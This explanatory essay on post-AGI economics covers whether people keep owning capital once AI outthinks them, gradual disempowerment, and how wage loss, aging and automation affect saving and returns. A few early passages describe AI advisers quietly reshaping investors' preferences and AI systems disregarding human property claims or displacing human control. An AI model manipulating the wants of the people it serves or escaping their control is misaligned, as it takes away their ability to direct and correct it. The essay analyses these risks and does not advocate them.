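Trammell and Patel's forecast that a few families would own nearly everything assumes that ownership keeps its meaning. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that their conclusion follows from their premises but thinks several of the premises are unstated and unlikely to hold:

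- People survive, and go on owning most of the capital.
- They control their investments and choose sensibly, even though AI thinks far better than they do.
- Courts and governments respect private property indefinitely and at any scale, up to the ownership of whole galaxies.
- A human government can tax capital and actually collect the money.

Mowshowitz also finds it unclear whether Trammell and Patel assume that voters control this government.

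The premise about who owns capital has a problem whether or not the law lets AI systems own property. If it does, the wealth of AI systems that invest for the highest return will outgrow that of human owners. If it does not, Mowshowitz thinks, AI systems will find it hard to trade, and property law may stop working well. The second argument is weaker, because companies already sign contracts and hold assets on behalf of human shareholders, and an AI could act through a company in the same way.

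People could lose control of their capital without noticing, because AI could change what they want. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, a 2026 reply to Trammell and other economists, Kulveit compares people dealing with far more capable AI to five-year-olds dealing with their parents. A child has real preferences, but her parents can change most of them, often just by explaining things or showing her something new. If an AI adviser shaped an investor's wants in this way, she would still own her shares and would sincerely approve of whatever the adviser did with them.

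Kulveit also notes that a property right is often just a row in a database that a state or company runs, and that it lasts only while someone with power enforces it. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on such rights against superintelligent AI to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. Trammell and Patel's own proposal for a heavy tax on capital assumes that governments may override property claims when enough people want them to.

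Kulveit also warns about long chains of assumptions. If an analysis rests on ten crucial assumptions and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, there is only a 0.6 percent chance that all of them are. That figure treats the assumptions as independent, but a society that protects elections probably also protects property. The same arithmetic counts against Kulveit, because gradual disempowerment needs several trends to continue together. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. Mass unemployment might instead lead to unrest or bans that stop the process partway.

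Some writers doubt that owning capital would matter. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* raises the question of why anyone would need to own robots if AI could satisfy every material want. Mowshowitz would let other people own galaxies in return for a long and comfortable life, and thinks a very small tax could pay for everyone's comfort. But somebody would have to be willing and able to collect that tax, and Mowshowitz expects voters to lose their power over governments once they no longer supply economic or military strength.

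### Do retirees show that people can live safely without working?

Retired people live without wages and keep their votes and property. Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, uses them as a model for all of humanity. Hanson imagines an economy run by computer emulations of human brains, in which people live on their investments. In this scenario, the emulations have as little reason to rob people as workers have to rob retirees today. Hanson also warns that people without assets, insurance or charity could starve in a robot economy. A 2016 post on Econlib, an economics site, summarizes this picture as one where robots would dominate people no more than rank-and-file workers dominate shareholders. The comparison is less comforting if robots are more like managers, who often get their way against shareholders.

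In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that people have reasons other than kindness not to rob a group. Robbing any group takes difficult coordination among everyone else, and each robbery makes the next one easier, so each robber has to fear becoming a victim. The intended victims would also hear of the plan early, suggest other targets and have friends among the planners.

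The objection that workers protect retirees because they expect to retire themselves is partly right. A pay-as-you-go pension depends on each generation of workers expecting the next one to pay in turn, and neither an AI nor a billionaire who owns one is counting on such a pension. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because workers also let disabled people vote and idle heirs keep their money, though few workers expect to become severely disabled or inherit a fortune. Hanson's argument requires only that the strong cannot be sure who would lose protection next.

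AI systems might be sure that a robbery of people would not spread to machines, and they would then have little to fear from taking part. A reader of Hanson's post *Retiring Humans* commented that robots have a clear characteristic to coordinate around. Retirees also live among their own children, who staff the courts and hospitals. And every country with retirees still depends on its workers, so no country's treatment of retirees is evidence of how a society would treat people when almost nobody's work matters. Even the Gulf oil monarchies, which come closest, rely on millions of foreign workers.

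Hanson would let robots live, trade and own property under the same laws as people, so that they have a stake in those laws. The LessWrong essay instead recommends preventing independent AI populations that can trade and support themselves. Hanson's plan gives AI a reason to defend property in general, but it also starts the dilution the essay describes. The essay's plan avoids that dilution as long as no one breaks the ban.

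### Could democracy outlast the need for workers?

Trammell and Patel consider the argument that workers won the vote because industry needed them and would lose it when that need ended. They answer that people can get power from being able to destroy things, even if nobody needs their labor. AI may spread this kind of power widely, for example by making it easier to engineer a virus. They think a society could, with some imagination, turn this power into a peaceful say over laws and resources. They compare this to physical fitness, which people once got from work and now get at the gym.

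They also expect redistribution to become easier while democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to let people keep most of their income to encourage hard work, and the public tends to see income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages.

One member of Kulveit's group replied in a comment under the essay that a virus kills people but leaves data centers running, so it threatens a state less as more of the state runs on computers. If people could threaten a state this way, it would also have a strong motive to confine them or keep their numbers small. This convincingly answers the argument about weapons, but it does not rule out people defending themselves with votes and laws while those are still effective. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate form for AI agents, relies on people still being able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

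Kulveit and colleagues think elections could continue but matter less each year. Politicians would ask AI what laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean, while companies used their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. How much people stand to lose depends on how well institutions serve them now, which *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* argues Kulveit and colleagues may have misjudged. If governments already respond poorly to voters, people have weaker means of correcting a slow decline than Kulveit and colleagues assume.

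*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more hopeful that the people at the top could keep control. It argues that leaders with truthful AI could ask it whether they were losing control, and that only a few governments and companies would have to cooperate to prevent that loss. It roughly guesses that extreme concentration of power is about ten times as likely as a future in which AI does what its owners want and everyone still loses influence. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes AI that concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but extreme outcome. For a family living on modest savings, losing power to a few other people could be almost as bad as losing it to machines.

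The critique also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, with much better information and AI's help. That is plausible if the decline takes 50 years, but in Korinek and Suh's fastest scenario, wages collapse after about three years.

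## What losing wages does to a household's saving, before and after

A household with years of warning can save heavily while it still earns wages, but one with no warning has to live on what it has already saved. Sachs and Kotlikoff, in whose models later generations end up poorer, assume that saving falls along with wages. Other economists expect people to save more once they see the loss coming, and some expect people to save less because they think they will be richer in the future.

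### One worker with and without warning

The worker in the life-cycle example works from 25 to 65, dies at 85, earns no interest on her savings and spends the same amount every year. If her wage is 1 a year, she saves a third of it and has 13.3 when she retires.

Suppose AI halves her wage at 45. If this surprises her, she has 6.7 saved and 10 in pay still to come, so she can spend 0.42 a year for her remaining 40 years. She saves a sixth of her smaller wage and retires with 8.3. If she had known at 25, she would have expected lifetime pay of 30 and spent 0.5 a year throughout. She would have saved half her wage until 45 and nothing afterward, and retired with 10.

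| What happens at 45 | Wealth at 45 | Wealth at 65 | Yearly spending after 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage continues | 6.7 | 13.3 | 0.67 |
| Wage halves, a surprise | 6.7 | 8.3 | 0.42 |
| Wage halves, known from 25 | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Wage stops, a surprise | 6.7 | 3.3 | 0.17 |
| Wage stops, known from 25 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 0.33 |

The warning lets her move some spending from the years before 45 to the years after, but it does not raise the total she can spend over her life.

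Whether a worker expects to lose wages also affects how much capital she owns. With a normal career, she owns an average of 6.7 between ages 25 and 85. The average is the same if she knows that her wage will halve or stop at 45, because she builds up savings sooner and holds them longer. A surprise loss lowers the average to 5 if the wage halves and to 3.3 if it stops. An economy full of forewarned workers could therefore have as much household wealth per person as today's, although everyone would live on less.

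Only people who still earn wages can save extra before losing them. Someone who turns 25 after machines have taken every job has no wages and saves nothing. Once the earlier generations have spent their extra savings in old age, the fall in saving that worries Sachs and Kotlikoff still happens.

### What higher returns change

At a 3 percent interest rate, the worker with a normal career needs to save about a sixth of her wage. At 6 percent, she needs to save 7 percent. But a 6 percent return also gives her a reason to postpone spending. If she lets her spending grow by 3 percent a year, she starts out saving 45 percent of her wage. Models of AI can disagree about whether saving rises or falls, partly because they make different assumptions about how willing people are to postpone spending.

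After a wage loss, high returns help people in proportion to what they already own. The 45-year-old whose wage stops without warning has savings of 6.7, and a return of just under 10 percent a year would let her keep spending as before until she dies. A 30-year-old would have savings of only 1.7 and would need 40 percent a year to do the same. Trammell and Patel's illustrative return of 12.5 percent would be enough for the older worker but not the younger one.

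### Saving out of fear

Nobody knows at 25 what AI will do to her job at 45. Suppose the worker believes there is a probability p that her wage will stop at 45, and that otherwise it will continue. Suppose also that losing a tenth of her spending hurts her equally whether she is rich or poor. With no interest, the fraction s of her wage that she saves before 45 then satisfies

1/(1 − s) = 2p/s + 2(1 − p)/(1 + s)

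The left side is the value of spending a little more now, and the right side is the expected value of keeping it until after 45. If p is 0 she saves a third, and if p is 1 she saves two thirds. A 10 percent chance of the loss raises her saving to 42 percent. The expected drop in her lifetime pay alone would raise it only to 37 percent, and the rest is precautionary saving, which people do because a bad outcome would hurt so much. If the loss never comes, she retires with 14.2, more than if she had expected no loss.

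Public benefits or insurance would reduce precautionary saving, and people who already spend all they earn can do little of it. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar 2026) models a whole economy in which households move at random between low-skilled and high-skilled work and save partly because they cannot insure against moving down. In the unfavorable scenario, automation cuts the work available to low-skilled people, makes it harder to move up, makes old equipment obsolete faster and gives the gains to a few owners. Capital ends up lower in the long run than it would be without automation, even though households have more reason to save as a precaution. With larger productivity gains, less obsolescence and broader ownership, it ends up higher.

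Bayraktar treats the unfavorable case as a stress test with severe assumptions. At the level of automation that firms choose, capital loses about 18 percent of its value each year, up from 6 percent before. That would shrink the capital stock no matter how much people wanted to save. Bayraktar also compares the two scenarios with American data on AI adoption, investment, pay and share ownership, and places the current economy near the boundary between them.

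### A race to own the AI

People might also save more because they expect wealth to decide who owns the AI. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models an economy of identical households that expect AI to arrive but do not know when. On arrival, productivity growth jumps from 1.8 to 30 percent a year, and AI does all the work that people used to do. The total amount of labor stays the same, but the pay for it now goes to whoever controls the AI. Household i controls an amount of AI labor proportional to

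(k_i/K)^λ

where k_i is the household's wealth on the day AI arrives, K is average wealth, and λ measures how strongly wealth counts. If λ is 0, every household gets the same amount. If λ is 1, a household with twice the wealth gets twice the AI labor, and if λ is 2 it gets four times as much.

Each household therefore wants to be richer than the others on that day. Owning a bit more capital brings the usual return and also a premium equal to

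p × (λ/k) × V

where p is now the chance that AI arrives next year, k is the household's capital, and V is the value to it of all later pay for AI labor. Every household reasons in the same way, so they all save more and none of them gets ahead. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, because all of them would be better off if they could agree to save less.

The table gives first-year interest rates under two forecasts of when AI will arrive, one from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from the forecasting site Metaculus. The Metaculus forecast assigns a higher probability to AI arriving soon.

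| Forecast | One-year rate, no race (λ = 0) | One-year rate, race (λ = 1) | 30-year rate, no race | 30-year rate, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 3.1% | 9.9% | 7.2% | 12.2% |
| Metaculus | 3.1% | 16.3% | 5.7% | 12.5% |

Making wealth count for more adds little to the one-year rate, which is 18.5 percent on the Metaculus forecast with λ at 4. The effect on saving is much larger, and households start by saving about 80 percent of output. Maresca calls this extreme and expects obstacles missing from the model to moderate it. Without the race, saving falls and is negative for the first 5 to 12 years because people spend some of their expected wealth in advance.

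Heavy saving and high interest rates don't usually go together. They do in Maresca's model because capital counts toward a household's share of AI labor and bonds do not. A household that lends money instead of buying capital gets a smaller share, so borrowers have to pay it extra interest. If bonds counted too, they would pay the same return as capital, and the extra saving would push that return down. The prediction of high interest rates therefore depends on a fairly arbitrary detail, but the prediction of more saving does not.

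The race matters less if owners can keep building AI labor after AI arrives, as they can in Edhan and Hellman's model. Maresca fixes the amount of AI labor for simplicity and leaves the alternative to later work. Households in Maresca's model also start out equal, which makes ordinary workers' chances look better than they would be. A family with $33,000, the median net worth for people under 35, could save everything it earned for years and still be far behind, so a real race would mostly be among people who are already rich.

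### Why expected growth could weaken saving

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, make the opposite prediction about saving. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to put money aside now, and people who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason at all. In both cases they save less or borrow more, and interest rates rise. The textbook version of this logic is

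r = ρ + σg + m

where r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ and σ again stand for impatience and dislike of uneven spending, g is the expected growth of spending and m is the yearly chance of extinction. If ρ is 1 percent, σ is 1, g is 2 percent and m is zero, the interest rate is 3 percent. If people expect growth to jump to 30 percent in 20 years' time, the yield on a 30-year bond should already be about 12 percent.

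Chow and colleagues support the link between growth and interest rates with two kinds of data. Inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada had higher yields before periods of faster growth. The researchers found similar results in 89 countries, using surveys of professional forecasters to separate expected inflation from interest rates. Earlier studies, which mostly used shorter-term rates or rougher measures of inflation, had found a weaker or even negative link.

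The argument applies to a household that shares in the growth. But a worker who expects AI to make the economy ten times larger and cut her own wage to zero has strong reason to save more. Maresca has since built a model with unequal households, and the paper's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), gives nearly the reverse of the earlier result. Growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero, and the extra return on shares over safe assets rises from 6 to over 20 percent. Whether AI raises or lowers interest rates seems to depend on whether bond buyers expect to gain from it.

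### What bond yields show

In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or investors were badly underestimating it. Yields have since risen a great deal. On December 2, 2026, the inflation-adjusted yield on 10-year US government bonds was 2.91 percent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

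That is high by recent standards, but about what the formula gives for ordinary growth of 2 percent. If investors were sure that 30 percent growth would begin in eight years, the 10-year yield would be nearly 9 percent. Investors may still think such growth is possible, because a small chance of it would raise yields much less.

The rise in yields has other explanations. When long-term borrowing costs reached their highest in decades in August, commentators cited fears of war, supply shocks and inflation, according to National Mortgage News' *Global bond slump sends long-term borrowing costs to highest in decades* (2026). CBS News' *Why the bond market is freaking out* also points to inflation, which could lead the Federal Reserve to raise rates. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that most of the rise in 10-year yields between February and September was in real (inflation-adjusted) yields.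 That rules out higher expected inflation as the main direct cause, but investors who expect the Fed to fight inflation would demand higher real yields too. Companies borrowing to build data centers could also raise real yields without any change in household saving.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) offers a more direct test, measuring how yields moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The drop was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Excluding any one, two or three releases did not eliminate the drop.

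Falling yields are the opposite of what Chow and colleagues would expect from good news about AI. They could mean that bond buyers expect slower growth in their own spending, as in Maresca's newer model, or that AI gains go to wealthy people who save a lot, as Caballero argues. Investors might also think that AI will improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi's simplified model suggests that greater uncertainty about spending plays little part, which counts slightly against precautionary saving as an explanation. But that model treats the country as one household, so it would not capture people's fear of losing their own jobs. Andrews and Farboodi's data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the falls in yields are small compared with the rise during 2026.

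Philip Lane of the European Central Bank argues in *AI and monetary policy* (2026) that optimism about AI would raise investment and lower saving, while fear of displacement would raise saving. He considers the net effect on interest rates uncertain. He also doubts that households would spend gains they have not yet received, since each is very uncertain about its own income.

### How much Americans are saving

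American households do not appear to be saving more so far. They saved 4.1 percent of their after-tax income in October 2026, or $1.00 trillion at an annual rate, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026*. The month's changes in income and spending imply a rate of about 3.6 percent in September. The average from 2000 to 2019 was 5.2 percent, according to *How Much Does US Growth Depend on AI Investment?* by Duarte, an economist at a German investment firm's research institute.

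The official saving rate is much lower than the third of pay that the worker in the example saves, but the two are not comparable because the official rate subtracts what retired people draw from their savings. In the example, retirees draw down as much as workers save, so the national rate would be zero. A change in the rate is more informative than its level. If every worker under 45 came to believe they had a 10 percent chance of losing all their wages at 45, total saving in the example would at first rise by at least 4.5 percent of all wages, which would be easy to notice.

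Rising share prices could hide a smaller change in saving by workers worried about their jobs. The BEA leaves gains on shares out of income, so a family that spends some of its gains appears to save less even as its wealth grows. Duarte thinks higher prices for AI-related shares help explain the low saving rate. Marketplace's *The economy grew 3.4% this summer* (2026) reported that consumers kept spending by saving less, and that AI-driven stock gains were supporting richer households. Since the top tenth of households own most shares, their spending could easily outweigh extra saving by worried workers. If AI shares crashed, those households might save more for reasons unrelated to jobs.

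### What people keep after losing a job

The best evidence of what follows an unplanned wage loss comes from past layoffs. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found in 1993 that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost jobs at struggling firms in the 1980s had long-run earnings losses averaging about 25 percent a year. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter reported in 2011 that American men with at least three years in a job lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their earlier pay in a mass layoff, or 2.8 years if national unemployment was above 8 percent at the time.

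In the household example, a surprise 25 percent pay cut at 45 reduces wealth at 65 from 13.3 to 10.8. The real loss is probably larger, because many people spend months without pay and must live on their savings. The doubling of losses in bad times is also a reason to worry about AI. Workers who lose jobs in an ordinary year can look for work while other employers are still hiring, but labor-displacing AI could affect many occupations at once.

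Evidence on withdrawals from retirement accounts is weaker. HRTechCube's *New Research* reports that 35 percent of 2,063 full-time workers said they had taken a hardship withdrawal, in a survey by Economist Enterprise supported by the investment manager Nuveen. But Vanguard, which runs many workplace plans, recorded such withdrawals by just under 5 percent of its participants in 2024, though that covers only one year. Everyone surveyed also still had a job, so the survey doesn't measure what displaced workers withdraw.

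Job loss often turns into early retirement. Sewin Chan and Ann Huff Stevens (2001) found that people who lost a job at around 55 were, four years later, about 20 percentage points less likely to be working than similar people who had kept theirs. The TIAA Institute's *Bridging the gaps in retirement expectations* found, in a survey of 1,591 adults, that retirees had left work at 57 on average, while people not yet retired expected to stop at 62. The institute's parent company, the pension provider TIAA (2026), listed job loss among the causes of retirees' regrets about saving.

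The five-year gap is probably exaggerated, because the survey stopped at age 75 and its retirees exclude anyone still working at 66 or 70. Still, if the worker in the example plans to retire at 62 but has to stop at 57, she loses five years of saving and adds five years of spending. She must then live on 29 percent less than she planned, before counting any public pension.

### When young workers lose the first rungs

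Losing wages early in a career affects saving differently from losing them late. In the model by Asriyan and colleagues, people choose between a job with a steady wage and a junior job that pays less but leads to a senior one. When machines take over junior tasks, junior pay falls to the cost of the machine, and senior pay rises because senior workers have more cheap help.

For example, suppose senior work receives 60 percent of output, so that a junior earns 0.4 and a senior earns 0.6. If a machine can do the junior's work for 0.3, the junior wage falls to 0.3 and the senior wage rises to 0.73. A person who wants to spend evenly over the two periods, and who can borrow without interest, used to borrow 0.1 when young and now borrows 0.21. In the model, young people who choose the career ladder borrow from those in steady jobs, and they now start adult life deeper in debt. Many real workers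 could not borrow that much and would spend less while young.

Asriyan and colleagues find a similar pattern in American data on industrial robots. Where robots mostly took over junior tasks, employment fell more, the average worker became older, and pay rose more steeply with age. This evidence concerns factories rather than AI. GDP still grew slightly in their simulation of robots.

Earning more of one's pay later in life also leaves people more exposed to a second shock. Suppose the worker in the 40-year example earns 0.75 a year until 45 and 1.25 afterward. Her lifetime pay is unchanged, and without interest she still retires with 13.3. But at 45 she has saved 1.7 instead of 6.7. If AI then takes over senior work too, she has only a quarter as much savings to live on. With interest, she also loses years of growth. At 5 percent, a dollar saved at 25 is worth about $7 at 65, compared with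 $2.65 for a dollar saved at 45.

The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement among workers as a whole. Young people affected by such a gap would lose their early retirement contributions, and often their employers' too. The gap alone does not prove that AI caused it, or that these people will still earn less at 40.

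In an October 2026 TIAA survey, 40 percent of respondents, and 51 percent of Gen Z, said AI at work threatened their retirement plans. A third of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could disrupt their careers or lower their pay before they could retire comfortably. Cameron (2026), in *Why Gen Z’s wealth-building future could be threatened by AI*, reports these results and the economist Teresa Ghilarducci's warning that workers whose early careers are disrupted contribute less to retirement savings and have less time for those savings to grow.

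A second survey, which the polling firm Ipsos ran for the financial company Thrivent, found the same difference between generations. *Younger Americans fear AI's retirement impact, Thrivent finds* (InvestmentNews, 2026) reports that about 63 percent of Gen Z and 59 percent of Millennials expected AI job cuts to hurt their retirement, compared with 49 percent of older groups. The survey had 2,032 respondents (Ipsos, *Thrivent Financial Retirement Expectations Survey*, 2026), so the gap is too large to be chance. The life-cycle hypothesis would predict this gap, since the young have the most future wages to lose.

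There is little sign that the worry has led them to save more. A U.S. Bank survey of 5,000 adults, also described by Cameron, found that Gen Z began building wealth at 19 on average, compared with 25 for Millennials and 29 for Gen X. But nobody in Gen Z is old enough to report having started at 35, so their average would be lower even if habits had never changed.

### The records that could settle it

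The Survey of Consumer Finances samples different families each time, so it cannot show whether a particular worker saved more before her pay fell. Tax records could, because employers report each worker's wages and 401(k) contributions to the IRS, and the firms that run retirement accounts report IRA contributions and withdrawals. Linking these records to people's occupations would let researchers compare workers of the same age, pay and savings whose jobs differ in exposure to AI.

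If fear or a race for ownership drives saving, exposed workers should raise their contributions while their pay is still steady. If expected growth matters more, contributions should fall most among people who own many shares. After a layoff, the same records would show how much people withdrew and the age at which they stopped earning for good.

Researchers would also need to ask people how likely they think they are to lose their jobs to AI, then track the same people's saving over the next few years. Without that question, researchers could not distinguish a worker who expected the loss but could not afford to save from one who did not expect it.

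## What aging and automation together do to saving and returns

Existing owners pull further ahead of new savers when returns are higher. Suppose a family leaves $1 million invested for 30 years, while a worker who starts with nothing saves $10,000 a year. If both earn 1.6 percent a year, the family ends up with about four times as much as the worker. If both earn 6 percent, it ends up with about seven times as much.

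Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026), in *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power*, project a lower return in 2100 if the world ages while automation continues at its recent pace, and a higher one if AI also transforms production. Aging pushes returns down and automation pushes them up, and economists disagree about which effect will be larger.

### Two forces on one price

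Both forces appear in a simple identity:

yield = α / (K/Y)

The yield is what a dollar of capital earns in a year before tax and depreciation. Aging lowers the yield by raising K/Y, the ratio of the value of all capital to yearly output, while automation raises the yield by raising α, the capital share.

Aging raises K/Y in two ways. People who expect to live longer save more for retirement. And when fewer young people start work each year, older people, who own more, make up a larger share of the population, so there is more capital for each worker. In the interest-free life-cycle example, with 40 years of work and 20 of retirement, household wealth equals ten years of income. Living five years longer in retirement raises this to 12.5. If instead each year's group of new workers is 1 percent smaller than the last, it rises to about 11.4. Both changes together raise it to about 14.6.

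Firms will use this extra capital only if it becomes cheaper, so the return falls until they are willing to use all of it. Automation increases the amount they want, because a firm that can buy a machine to do a clerk's job has a new use for capital and will pay more to get it.

In Benzell and colleagues' simulation of ordinary automation, the capital that American firms use grows from 3.0 years of output in 2017 to 5.8 years in 2100, while the capital share rises only from 34 to 37 percent. The yield therefore falls from about 11 to 6 percent. If the capital share were 60 percent, as in their most extreme AI scenario, the same 5.8 years of capital would yield about 10 percent.

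A lower return does not always reduce inequality at the top. If people lived longer, death would break up fortunes less often, and in Moll and colleagues' model that lowers the return without thinning the top tail.

### Whether the old run down their wealth

Charles Goodhart and Manoj Pradhan argued in 2020 that aging will raise interest rates. Retired people consume without producing, so an older world would save less, and borrowers would compete for scarcer savings.

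Low saving need not raise the yield on capital, because the yield depends on how much capital there is per worker, and that can be high even when the saving rate is low. In the version of the life-cycle example where each group of new workers is 1 percent smaller than the last, retired people sell more assets than workers buy, and total saving is about −11 percent of income. Wealth is still higher relative to income than in a stable population, because the number of workers shrinks as fast as the wealth does.

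Auclert, Malmberg and colleagues (2021), in *Demographics, Wealth, and Global Imbalances in the Twenty-First Century*, measure this effect for 25 countries. They hold wealth and earnings at each age fixed at the levels in household surveys and change only the number of people at each age to match population forecasts. Suppose the average worker earns $60,000 and owns $300,000, and the average retired person owns $600,000. With three workers for every retired person, wealth per worker is $500,000, or 8.3 years of pay. With two, it is $600,000, or 10 years of pay, although nobody has changed their behavior.

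In a 2020 draft, Auclert and colleagues found that this effect would add wealth worth 82 percent of a year's GDP in Japan over the rest of the century, and 310 percent in India. Japan's population is already old, while most of India's aging is still to come. They conclude that aging will lower returns and increase lending between countries, even in a fuller model where bequests, saving and taxes also respond to aging. In 2024 slides, they add that wealth has grown relative to GDP since the mid-20th century while returns on it have fallen. This is weaker evidence, because rising house and share prices also increase wealth relative to GDP and reduce the income from each dollar of wealth.

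The dispute is about whether future retirees will behave like today's. If retirees in the example came to hold only $300,000 each, wealth per worker would fall from $500,000 to $450,000 even as the population aged. Long illnesses or expensive care could cause such a decline. So far, the wealth of the oldest American families shows little sign of one.

A newer paper by Auclert, Malmberg, Rognlie and Ludwig Straub (2025) compares the growth of savings with the growth in the supply of assets, including government debt. Benzell and colleagues say it concludes that the return will be higher in 2100 than it is today. They object that it compares long-run states, though economies can take decades to get halfway from one to another, and that it lets American policy influence a return that world markets set. The first objection is fair, but the second is too strong for an economy as large as the United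 States, whose borrowing can move world interest rates.

### Robots where middle-aged workers are scarce

Aging also adds to the demand for capital, because firms that cannot find enough workers buy machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Demographics and Automation*, tested this using data on industrial robots. In their theory, middle-aged people do much of the manual work in factories, so a country with many old people and few middle-aged ones runs short of production workers. In their 2018 working paper, they found that robots in the United States mainly replaced workers aged 36 to 55.

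The main data cover robots in about 60 countries between 1993 and 2014. Acemoglu and Restrepo measure aging by the ratio of people over 55 to people aged 21 to 55. A country that ages quickly could buy many robots for an unrelated reason, such as a large car industry, so they use birth rates from the 1950s to the 1980s to predict how fast each country would age. Those birth rates largely determined the number of middle-aged workers decades later and were not a response to robot adoption.

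Countries where the ratio of older to middle-aged workers rose by 10 percentage points more added about 0.9 more robots per thousand workers, when the average increase was about 3. Aging accounts for roughly 35 percent of the differences between countries in robot adoption. Countries that aged faster also invented more automation technology, and within the United States, areas that aged faster had more robot-related business.

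The response was strongest in industries that rely heavily on middle-aged workers and in those that are easiest to automate, such as car and electronics manufacturing. In the industries that were easier to automate, productivity rose and the labor share fell relative to other industries. So owners' share of income can rise even when robots fill a shortage of workers. The 2018 version adds that aging could raise or lower overall productivity once firms respond with new technology.

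Automation is much easier on workers when it fills a shortage than when it displaces people. Suppose a factory needs 100 welders and only 80 are left because the others have retired. If it buys 20 robots, nobody loses a job, although the remaining welders miss the raise that the shortage would have brought them. If 100 welders are available and the factory buys the same 20 robots, 20 people have to look for other work, and their competition lowers pay in the jobs they look for. The retired welders were going to live on savings and pensions anyway, while the displaced welders lose their wages at the age when people usually save the most.

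AI might be closer to the second case in the United States and to the first in East Asia. In the population forecasts that Benzell and colleagues use, the number of people aged 25 to 54 falls between 2017 and 2050 by 30 percent in China and by a third in Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Hong Kong combined. It rises by 8 percent in the United States, assuming continued immigration. Robots replaced middle-aged factory workers, while the clearest employment gap in jobs exposed to AI is among people in their early twenties. Aging countries are short of young people too, so AI that did junior office work could be welcome in Seoul but cause unemployment in a younger city such as Lagos.

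### When AI raises both returns and wages

Wabenga Yango's *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) combines both forces in a small overlapping-generations model. People work in one period and retire in the next. Young people decide how much to save and how many children to have, and each child takes up about 19 percent of a parent's working time. Firms use workers, ordinary capital and a separate stock of AI capital.

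Wabenga Yango first simulates a small, temporary rise in AI productivity. The return on AI capital rises by 0.43 percent and the general interest rate by 0.08 percent, and savers move money from ordinary capital into AI. Output initially rises by 0.11 percent and wages by about 0.03 percent. People have slightly more children because they are richer.

When people in the model live longer, workers cut their spending by 0.2 percent to save more, and the interest rate falls by about 0.2 percent. Wages rise by 0.14 percent because each worker has more capital to use. Births fall by about 0.2 percent, which leaves fewer workers in the next generation and lowers returns further.

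Wages go up in both cases, but for AI this depends on how easily it replaces people. If the AI stock grows by 1 percent and everything else stays the same, the wage changes by

(1 − α − ρ)s percent

where α is ordinary capital's share of output, s is AI's share of the income that workers and AI earn together, and ρ = 1 − 1/σ, with σ the elasticity of substitution between workers and AI. The term (1 − α)s is the gain from higher output, and ρs is the loss from displacement. With α at 0.33, σ at 2 and s at 0.206, 10 percent more AI raises output by 1.4 percent and the wage by 0.35 percent, while the labor share falls by 1 percent. If σ were 5 and s stayed the same, the wage would fall by about 0.3 percent.

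The wage falls whenever σ is above 1/α, or about 3, the same threshold Edhan and Hellman found. Wabenga Yango considers such values implausible because most published estimates are between 0.4 and 0.7, and even the high ones reach only about 1.3. But those estimates measure how firms replaced workers with earlier machines, so they are weak evidence about AI that can do the whole job. Full automation would put σ far above 3.

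The size of the effects is also hard to interpret. A period in this model lasts a generation, but ordinary capital loses only 8 percent of its value per period, a normal rate for one year. At that annual rate, capital would lose about 92 percent of its value over 30 years. The directions of the changes are more reliable than their sizes. The result that longer lives explain 96 percent of the fluctuations in output reflects an assumption that both kinds of shock are equally large.

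Retired people own the capital in this model, so they gain most when AI first improves. When someone dies, her savings go to surviving people of her own age, so nobody inherits from a parent and each generation has to buy its capital out of wages and profits. Under this assumption, an inheriting class like the one Trammell and Patel expect cannot form.

### One world return and very unequal wages

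Benzell and colleagues model 17 regions that contain 99 percent of the world's people. Saving behavior is similar to that in *Robots Are Us*, which Benzell and Kotlikoff also worked on. People live for up to 100 years, save for old age and do not plan to leave anything to adult children. But they cannot buy an annuity, which pays an income for life, so they die with money unspent, and their children inherit it. Children have the same skill level as their parents.

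Capital can move freely between regions, so the return is the same everywhere. Each region decides every year whether to adopt the newest technology, which uses more capital and less labor. That technology raises the American capital share to 60 percent by 2050 in the "transformative" scenario, compared with 37 percent under ordinary automation.

The table shows the after-tax world return and approximate total pre-tax wages in trillions of 2017 dollars. The wages are the paper's output figures multiplied by labor's share, excluding fossil fuel income.

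| | 2050, ordinary automation | 2050, transformative AI | 2100, ordinary automation | 2100, transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World return | 2.8% | 7.4% | 1.6% | about 6% |
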